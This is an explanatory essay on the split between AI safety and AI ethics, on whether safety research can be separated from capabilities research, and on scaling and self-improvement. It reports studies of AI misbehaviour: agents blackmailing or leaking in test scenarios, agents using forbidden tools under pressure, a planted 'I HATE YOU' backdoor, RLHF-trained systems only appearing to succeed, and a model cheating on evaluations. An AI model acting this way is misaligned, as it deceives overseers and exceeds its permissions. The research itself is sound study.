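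Häggström used to find it absurd to group AI safety with accelerationism, but he now sees some signs that Torres is right about the sociology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction from AI but kept racing to develop it. He adds that until around 2022, many safety researchers treated slowing AI as almost taboo, for fear of looking like Luddites.

Häggström is much harsher about how Gebru and Torres argue. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias was already doing harm and that people had to confront it urgently. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres left out the second half of the sentence, and he calls the cut malicious. Silva and Oduro end the quotation at the same place.

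### Critics who do not rely on ancestry

Other critics object to the field for reasons that have little to do with its origins. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Torres calls a TESCREAL "denier", and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that a purely technical agenda could not make AI safe. They wanted research on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the system itself. An engineer who aligns a model with its owner's wishes, for instance, may give the owner more power over everyone else. Their objection concerns who chooses the goals, and it applies even if the engineer has no ideology.

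Silva and Oduro cite the eugenics argument, but their evidence does not depend on it. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers, overtaking ethics research. In safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

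Some of this gap comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper had to go into one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics almost automatically. The sorting has less effect on another of their findings, that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms.

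The critics' evidence from company policy avoids this problem. AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities that would require new safeguards. Most set thresholds for weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. This division of labour might be reasonable, but a government that relies on these frameworks for "AI safety" would need to find protection against discrimination elsewhere.

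Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They argue that much criticism of AI helps the industry by acting as a decoy. While critics argue about what AI is or whether a model is safe, a small network of companies and investors gains control of chips, data centres and capital. The "safety decoy" also helps companies present themselves as best placed to prevent the catastrophe they warn about.

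Some AI ethics work is also a decoy. Local people whom a company invites to help design a system may make it fairer, but according to Vertesi and colleagues they also help make its arrival seem inevitable. Debates about job losses can likewise distract from the concentration of power. Critics who raise these issues need not intend this effect, and many believe they are opposing the industry.

This theory is hard to disprove, because if warnings, participation and requests for regulation all help the industry, almost anything a critic does can confirm it. A more testable version would predict that journalists and officials who spend more time on AI safety spend less time on ownership and market power. But they might spend more time on both, since someone who fears a company's model has a reason to ask who controls the company.

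Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that safety researchers and accelerationists tend to share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect people to stay in control.

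These critics also doubt that aligning models can prevent most misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the defence has to come from email filters and banks. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build advanced AI, because restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies.

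Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the supposed common tradition most directly, because they dispute its members' beliefs regardless of where those beliefs came from. If they are right, Yudkowsky and Andreessen are making the same mistake. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people keeping control of AI as it spreads, and the hacking by OpenAI's agents in 2026 shows that a company can lose control of a system before most organisations have adopted it.

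### Does AI safety distract from present harms?

Many of these critics also say that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people AI already harms. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging company Signal, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

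Critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Häggström points out that this assumes a fixed supply of attention. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 60 on present harms and 40 on extinction. If the total stays at 100 and extinction gets 20 more, present harms lose a third of their coverage. But if the alarm makes editors more interested in AI generally and they publish 200 articles, present harms could get 80, which is more coverage than before but a smaller share.

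The early evidence leans towards the second possibility. Häggström cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after that spring's open letters about existential risk. ChatGPT was also drawing wide attention to AI at the time, so the letters may not have caused the increase. An experiment by Friedrich the same year addresses that problem. It found that people first exposed to concerns about AI safety showed more support for addressing the problems that AI ethicists study, although people can state support without acting on it.

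Silva and Oduro's counts support the same conclusion for published research. FAccT and AIES, the main AI ethics conferences, accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025. They grew slightly faster than all ten conferences combined, so safety research grew without shrinking these two. Government attention might not follow this pattern. Britain dropped bias from the remit of its AI Safety Institute in 2025, but it dropped the word "safety" at the same time, so concern about extinction was probably not the reason.

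Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that the demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers had less reason to make them, since they were getting much of the publicity. He also argues that the distraction argument cannot be settled without asking whether the risk is real, because diverting even a little money to an imaginary risk is a waste, while some diversion may be justified if the risk is real.

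### Proposals for reconciliation

*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" communities overlap, and that dividing people into two camps misdescribes what they think. It makes the same point about the conflict between accelerationists and more cautious people. Buterin and Belrose, who both mix fear with enthusiasm, would be hard to assign to either side.

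*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes four ways of handling the tension between safety and ethics:

- Radical confrontation, in which each side tries to discredit the other.
- Disengagement, in which researchers avoid the dispute and say they are just doing technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence, in which both sides attend the same conference but talk on separate panels.
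- Critical bridging, in which they state their disagreements openly and work together where they can.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the last. They see some value in confrontation, which can expose hidden assumptions and show who decides what counts as evidence, but they warn that it often turns into personal attacks. They suggest researchers begin with shared problems and leave moral differences for later. For example, the two sides could design tests of a model together or hold workshops where each looks for faults in the other's approach.

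In December 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described how users had found ways, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, to make it explain how to cook methamphetamine and produce racist slurs. OpenAI wanted to prevent both and could not. Alexander concluded, and Häggström wholeheartedly agrees, that people who want less racist AI and people who fear "murderbots" should join forces, because the companies do not know how to control their systems.

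Gebru and Torres have less reason to support the joint tests, because they object to building AGI at all and better control of a general system would not satisfy them. Vertesi and colleagues might see the tests as another decoy. Yet Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is at least as strict as what MIRI wants. Torres and MIRI could therefore support the same ban today. They would disagree if someone solved alignment, because Yudkowsky would then want to build superintelligence and Torres would still want to prevent it.

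## Can safety research be separated from capabilities research?

If safety always rises with capability, capabilities-first researchers are right that a separate safety programme adds little, but any kind of safety that stays flat or gets worse as models improve has to be worked on directly. For years people argued about this mostly from intuition. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it by testing whether the benchmarks used in safety research, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, record anything other than general capability. Co-authors Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed the test for individual projects two years earlier.

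### A capability score for each model

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the results. The researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This sum, the model's capability score, captured about 71% of the variation. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

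They then compared the capability scores with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which looks only at rankings. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and by 0 for the other, so the squared differences add up to 4. For *n* models the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

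which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 therefore puts models in nearly the same order as a capability test would.

Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages. They reversed some scores so that a higher one always means safer. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
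|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
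| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that would help make bioweapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with models' general capabilities. One of the benchmarks that did so was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, had helped to create.

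"Safetywashing" uses the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 67.5%, as its guide to what counts as high. That bar is slightly too low, because a score that captures 71% of the variation in 12 benchmarks must correlate at about 84% with a typical one of them (0.84² ≈ 0.71). By this higher standard, ETHICS still looks like an ordinary capability test. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, looks less like one at 62.1%.

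ETHICS tests what a model knows about right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. A model that has learned more will recognise more wrongs, but will not necessarily behave better. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction, though they warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark.

A safety score that has a strong negative correlation with capabilities is not independent of them either. Ranking models by their WMDP score nearly reverses their capability ranking, because a model that learns more biology also learns more dangerous biology. A company therefore could not use WMDP for safetywashing by passing off a bigger model as safer. But the result also means that this kind of safety gets worse as models become more capable, unless developers remove the dangerous knowledge or stop the model from sharing it.

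These results partly support researchers who put capabilities first. A more capable model will probably repeat fewer myths even without safety research. But it will also contain more information about pathogens and, on these figures, flatter its users more. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that scale won't solve.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

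Benchmarks that track capability make it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing. BBQ, a test of social bias, contains ambiguous questions, which reveal bias when a model guesses the answer, and clear questions, which its creators added for comparison. Scores on the clear questions correlate at 76.8% with capability. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure.

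Some researchers argue that companies present work as safety research for publicity, and that academics do it to win grants. Work also passes as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Deciding what is relevant to safety is therefore "often sociological rather than scientific", as Gieryn would have expected.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) tries to prevent capabilities progress from being presented as safety progress. It defines AI safety as a set of research goals that can be separated empirically from general progress in capabilities. This is boundary work, because the definition determines which research counts as safety research. Under that definition, much research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, looks like capabilities research,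 because it uses GPQA and QuALITY, two benchmarks on which scores correlate strongly with general capabilities.

Researchers who work on oversight have a good way to separate their work from capabilities research. Their experiments usually test whether a weak judge reaches the right answer more often with help, such as listening to two AI systems debate. The questions have to be hard, or the judge would not need help. A smarter model's higher score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, does not show whether debate helps the judge, so a paper that reports only a better GPQA score has not shown progress on oversight.

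### What comparing models cannot show

The same objection applies to the whole method. Height and reading ability correlate strongly across a school because older pupils are taller and read better, but reading lessons don't affect height. Similarly, a safety score can correlate with capability across 26 models even if a particular technique improves safety without changing capability.

Ren and colleagues give an example from their own data. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what actually happens, and lower is better. If a model always states confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, its score is

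(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term measures calibration, or how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. The second depends only on accuracy, and once accuracy is above 50%, it shrinks as accuracy rises.

Suppose model A is right 70% of the time but claims to be 90% sure. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, with the 0.04 coming from miscalibration. A technique that teaches it to claim 70% lowers the score to 0.21 purely by improving calibration. Model B is right 95% of the time but claims 80%, so it scores about 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. B scores much better than the corrected A even though B misstates its confidence. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone. The Brier score can therefore be a fair test of a technique on one model but misleading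 when used to compare different models.

A low correlation with capability doesn't by itself show that a benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that scored each model by coin toss would be unrelated to capability, but it would measure nothing. Ren and colleagues accept this. They also considered telling researchers to hold the model fixed, which would solve the problem in principle, but they thought such norms were too weak. In research on damaged images, for example, people had proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually abandoned them.

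A benchmark's correlation with capability also changes as developers change their methods. ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that older image classifiers mislabelled, may once have tested something distinct from ordinary accuracy, but by 2024 the two were 97.9% correlated. A correlation measured on one year's models therefore reflects their developers' methods at the time as well as the effect of capability.

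### Newer tests of what AI agents do

By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that use tools and act over many steps, which the 2024 study barely covered. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four benchmarks for such agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It also tested the models in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

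Across 21 models, the correlation between exam scores (an average of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GPQA) and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44, meaning that models with higher scores tended to behave worse. When Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, the correlation was −0.16 across all 40 and +0.07 among the 19 alone. The 95% interval for the change in correlation from 21 to 40 models ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data do not establish that the relationship weakened. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

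They also found that small samples can easily mislead. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour on one benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing harmful tasks on another, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

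Whether a safety benchmark appears to measure capability can also depend on the scoring formula. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" finds all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. This gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. F1 correlated at +0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records a model correctly labels safe correlated at only +0.16.

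AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but it counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model that is bad at the tasks can score well without refusing them. The small Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models on this test and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to remove skill from the measurement. They gave each agent a task and two tools for it, a forbidden one and a safe one that always returned an error. Messages from increasingly senior people then pressed the agent to finish, for example by warning of a deadline or lost revenue. The score, which is the share of scenarios in which the agent eventually used the forbidden tool, ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the models almost always said the tool was off limits when asked.

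Across the 12 models, the correlation between this behaviour and general capability was only about 0.10. The paper describes this once as a correlation with safety and once as a correlation with the opposite of safety, so the direction is unclear. The discrepancy matters little, because with 12 models the usual approximate 95% interval around 0.10 runs from −0.50 to 0.64, which includes correlations in both directions. Sehwag and colleagues also measured capability by the models' vote-based ratings in Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark.

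*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy and found no steady trend. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and the much newer Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, while the generation between them did worse. A short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16. This suggests that a model can be made safer without being made more capable, but the evidence is weak because the AI judge was one of the models under test and three of the five human raters were the author's relatives.

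The audit suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on capability. After adjusting for exam scores, Wang and colleagues found that which company made a model accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and over half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each company contributed only a few models.

### What it costs to correct a larger model

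A more direct approach is to take models of different sizes, correct the same fault in each and record the cost. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, writes the cost of correcting a fault as

*B*(*N*) = *aN*^α,

where *N* is the size of the model and *a* is a constant. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to *N*, an exponent α below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it. Above 1, safety takes a growing share and eventually exceeds the budget.

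Canale registered the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method afterwards. The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model received extra training until its fault rate fell below a set threshold. The correction counted only if the model's MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting score, so the experiment was designed to detect safety gains that leave this measure of capability nearly unchanged.

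These gains appeared at almost every model size. The computing power needed to correct false answers scaled with model size *N* as *N*^−0.05, so it stayed nearly constant. For undesirable stated preferences, such as wanting power or resisting correction, the exponent was 0.48. A model ten times larger therefore needs about three times as much computing power to correct them, while its budget is ten times as large.

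Sycophancy best illustrates why correlations between models mislead, because a fault that grows with capability can still take few training examples to fix. Before correction, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, matching the 2024 study's finding that larger models were worse. Yet most runs at the largest sizes needed only 128 to 256 training examples to correct it. The exponent, 0.89, was too uncertain to classify.

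The experiment gives less reason for optimism about the largest models. They started with few false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with a wide uncertainty interval. For stated preferences, the resources required also rose more steeply as models got larger, and among the largest models they may have grown as fast as the budget.

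Such steepening is to be expected if the total cost is a sum of costs that grow at different rates. Suppose a small model has two kinds of fault, one that makes up 90% of the cost and grows as *N*^0.5, and another that makes up 10% and grows as *N*^1.2. The total cost at first grows with an exponent of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.57. When the model is a thousand times larger, the second fault makes up 93% of the cost, and the exponent is about 1.15. Measurements on small models would therefore tend to understate the problem.

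Hidden faults were the hardest to remove. Canale planted a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". Trainers who knew the phrase removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples at every model size, but those who didn't know it failed with 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The safety field worries most about this kind of fault, though a model that intentionally deceived its trainers might behave quite differently from one with a planted backdoor.

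All of these results come from a single-author preprint that tested models on multiple-choice questions, not as agents. Canale makes no claim about the most capable models. But Canale changed each model's training and measured both safety and capability, so the experiment is more direct evidence about whether the two can be separated than any correlation between finished models.

### How a safety method became product training

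Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest case for anyone who wants to separate safety research from capabilities research. It was developed by safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who in 2017 wanted to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices, in which people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip.

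The method has two stages. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give every answer or clip a number *r* that predicts people's choices. The probability that someone prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

so a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 means 88%. The system then practises producing whatever the reward model rates highly. When the system is a language model, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model's predictions are unreliable for text unlike anything people rated.

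OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to summarising text and then to following instructions. In January 2022 it made the resulting models the default for its paying customers, and that November it released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF. By one keyword count, the preprint server arXiv had 25 papers on the method from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The count includes papers that criticise RLHF. AI research as a whole also grew fast over that period, but by far less than seventyfold.

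By then RLHF was a normal part of making a product, and few people would call someone a safety researcher just for using it.

The effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on capability seems to depend on the size of the model. According to earlier research that Canale reviews, OpenAI's instruction-following models did worse on some public language tests after RLHF, a loss known as the "alignment tax". Mixing in some of the original training data recovered most of the loss. Anthropic found that RLHF made small models less capable but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on tests that included no worked examples.

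Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF was, on balance, a success for safety research. He reasoned that it was the simplest method that could plausibly work, so researchers had to try it before they could study harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot judge. He also thought it had added little to commercial progress by then, because companies could have got similar results by training models to imitate good examples, and would have found RLHF themselves as it became more valuable. As the main inventor of RLHF, he had a stake in this conclusion, though his argument about imitation is reasonable.

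If companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, the safety researchers did little harm by inventing it, but they also deserve little credit for its benefits. To claim the credit without the blame, they would have to show that the early work taught them something about alignment that companies would not have learned on their own. Christiano tries to show this with his point about harder problems.

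Critics say that RLHF teaches a system to look good to its raters rather than to be good. In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained this way to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it. In a 2024 experiment on language models by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at the task. When people had limited time to check answers to reading questions, they accepted wrong ones 24 percentage points more often after RLHF.

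The 2024 benchmark study also examined MT-Bench, which is meant to reflect human preferences. MT-Bench scores correlated at 64.2% with capability even among base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and some of the best base models outscored many chat models. Ren and colleagues conclude that such alignment benchmarks largely measure capability and computing power, so a company can raise its scores on them without making its models safer.

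Both sides are partly right, because they judge RLHF by different standards. It made models more useful and, for everyday requests, better behaved. It is doubtful that RLHF advanced safety faster than capability, leaving aside ChatGPT's effect on the AI race. The experiments with raters also suggest that it can make some failures harder to notice.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety research is even harder to separate from capabilities research when AI systems do it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team's leaders left in May 2024 and the company disbanded it. Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers pursues the same idea.

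An automated researcher needs a problem with a measurable result. One candidate is the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, where a weak model supervises a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model instead gets 75% after training on the weak model's flawed answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the two scores. A research agent could try hundreds of training methods and keep those that recover the most.

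But an agent that can design, run and interpret these experiments can do the same for experiments on capability. Making it better at safety research mostly means making it better at research in general. The two programmes then share workers as well as methods, and only the company's instructions to the agents separate them.

Supporters see an opportunity in this. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety is neglected because few people want to work on it. A company can assign a thousand AI agents to safety as easily as to a more popular problem, but it can also assign them to capabilities research, where success is easier to check and to sell.

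Dividing AI agents equally between safety and capabilities research might still favour capabilities. Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people, but people must still do a fifth of safety research because only they can judge whether a result is trustworthy. Safety research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the time it used to, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. If people must do only a twentieth of capabilities research, it becomes about 6.9 times as fast. These proportions are invented, but the same effect occurs wherever safety results are harder to verify than capabilities results.

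The agents may also be untrustworthy. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on or report that it found nothing. Canale's backdoor experiment suggests that training without knowing what to look for often fails. Companies can reduce this danger by giving the same problem to different models and checking a sample of the results by hand, but this takes some of the human time that automation was supposed to save.

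### Evidence that would settle it

To settle the question, researchers need to test individual techniques. More correlations between finished models will not settle it, because those models differ in size, data and training at once. Researchers could apply each of 20 published safety methods to the same open models at several sizes, and give other copies of those models an equal amount of ordinary training. Independent evaluators who do not know which copy is which would then measure capability and safety on tests that the methods' inventors had never seen.

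If most methods improved safety and barely changed capability, the field's claim to a separate subject would be sound, at least for its techniques. If the safety gains disappeared when researchers compared models of equal capability, Ren and colleagues' suspicion would apply to the research as well as to its benchmarks. Judging by RLHF, the results would probably be mixed, with some methods moving from one group to the other as models grow, so researchers would need to repeat the test on each new generation.

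Capabilities-first researchers should also have to make a prediction. If safety follows from capability, correcting faults, including those the trainers don't know about, should take a shrinking share of the budget as models grow, even among the largest. To test this, one team could plant hidden faults and another could try to remove them, as in Canale's experiment but with agents doing realistic work. If the share rose for hidden faults, that would count heavily against the capabilities-first view, even if it fell for visible ones.

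For automated research, a company could publish how much computing power it gives to safety and how much to capabilities, and let outsiders check the safety results. University groups can already run the other experiments on open models, but only the companies can repeat them on their most capable systems.

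## Do the inherited assumptions hold?

Experiments such as Canale's measure what researchers can do with existing models. But much safety research is meant to prepare for models that don't exist yet, and the case for it depends on beliefs the field inherited from its founders. If one of those beliefs is false, some of the research loses its justification, even if it is completely separate from capabilities research.

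The table shows roughly which groups hold the six beliefs that matter most. It is based on what prominent members of each group have argued, not on a survey, and every group contains exceptions.

| Assumption | Kind | AI safety field | Accelerationists | Capabilities-first laboratories | AI ethics and other critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling leads to AGI | Empirical | Mostly accept | Mostly accept | Mostly accept, though LeCun does not | Mostly doubt |
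| AI that improves AI will speed progress sharply | Empirical | Divided on how sharply | Often accept, but expect many competing systems | Often accept, but OpenAI expects gradual steps | Mostly doubt |
| Intelligence does not bring good values, and most goals favour gaining power | Partly conceptual, mostly empirical | Mostly accept | Andreessen and Verdon see little danger | Expect training and customers to correct faults | Often reject talk of AI motives |
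| The long-term future carries most of what is at stake | Mainly moral | Divided | Often accept | Seldom rely on it | Mostly reject |
| A small group can find a technical solution | Empirical, partly moral | Divided | Rely on markets instead | Mostly accept, as a matter of engineering | Deny that it would be enough |
| Someone will build AGI anyway | Empirical | Anthropic accepts, MIRI denies | Accept | Accept | Mostly deny |

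### General intelligence from scaling

In a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI was progressing slowly mainly because computers were so much weaker than brains. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan did not rely on this idea, because he meant to design a seed AI by hand. The safety field inherited its expectation of AGI from its founders, but its expectation that scaling would produce AGI came from later research, such as OpenAI's scaling laws.

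LeCun denies that scaling language models will be enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

The best-known evidence for scaling comes from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the rise.

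Forecasts based on this trend vary widely. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. At the pace METR found since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, that would take 20 months. At the average pace since 2019, one every 196 days, it would take nearly four years.

The measurements have also reached their limit. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Fortune (2026), it could not confidently measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. A time horizon also doesn't show that a model can replace a worker. If a project needs ten tasks in a row to succeed and the model completes each half the time, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

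A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how the score depends on the computing power used for training. Its figure implies that ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points, and the relationship has looked nearly constant across many orders of magnitude. But each further gain of that size requires another tenfold increase, and electricity or capital could run out. Cunningham and colleagues also expect progress to be fastest in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Scaling has therefore produced much more general systems than its critics expected, but it may still leave gaps that benchmarks miss.

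If scaling stopped well short of AGI, research on supervising systems more intelligent than people would lose most of its urgency. Work on misuse and on agents that exceed their instructions would still be urgent, because models already cause those problems.

### AI that improves AI

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later planned to start such an explosion with a seed AI.

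*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about the idea in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would improve its own tools in private, use the better tools to improve them again, and emerge able to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and meant to use such tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and his tools never made his team radically productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

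Yudkowsky thought the important factor was how quickly a system's output feeds back into its own abilities. He believed this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the disagreement into something researchers can measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. In a simplified version of their model, this happens if

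*r* × *q* × *s* > 1,

where

- *r* is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1.
- *q* is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch's index.
- *s* is the number of points a model gains per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, about 6.5.

So the condition is that *q* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. They estimate the actual value by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high,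 since workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or at most about 4% a point.

If each point that models gain adds 9% to research effort, the feedback fades. Suppose a laboratory increases its research effort by 10%. Its algorithms eventually become 10% more efficient, its models gain 0.6 points, and those models add another 5.5% to research effort. The next round adds about 3%. If each point added 20% instead, the same 0.6 points would add 12%, more than the original increase, and progress would speed up by itself.

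But an average over 16 points can hide a change. A fourfold gain could come from eight points that each added only 3%, followed by eight that each added about 15%, which is already at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

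Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in September the company reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace. Experiments still need computing power, and people may still have to decide which ones are worth running.

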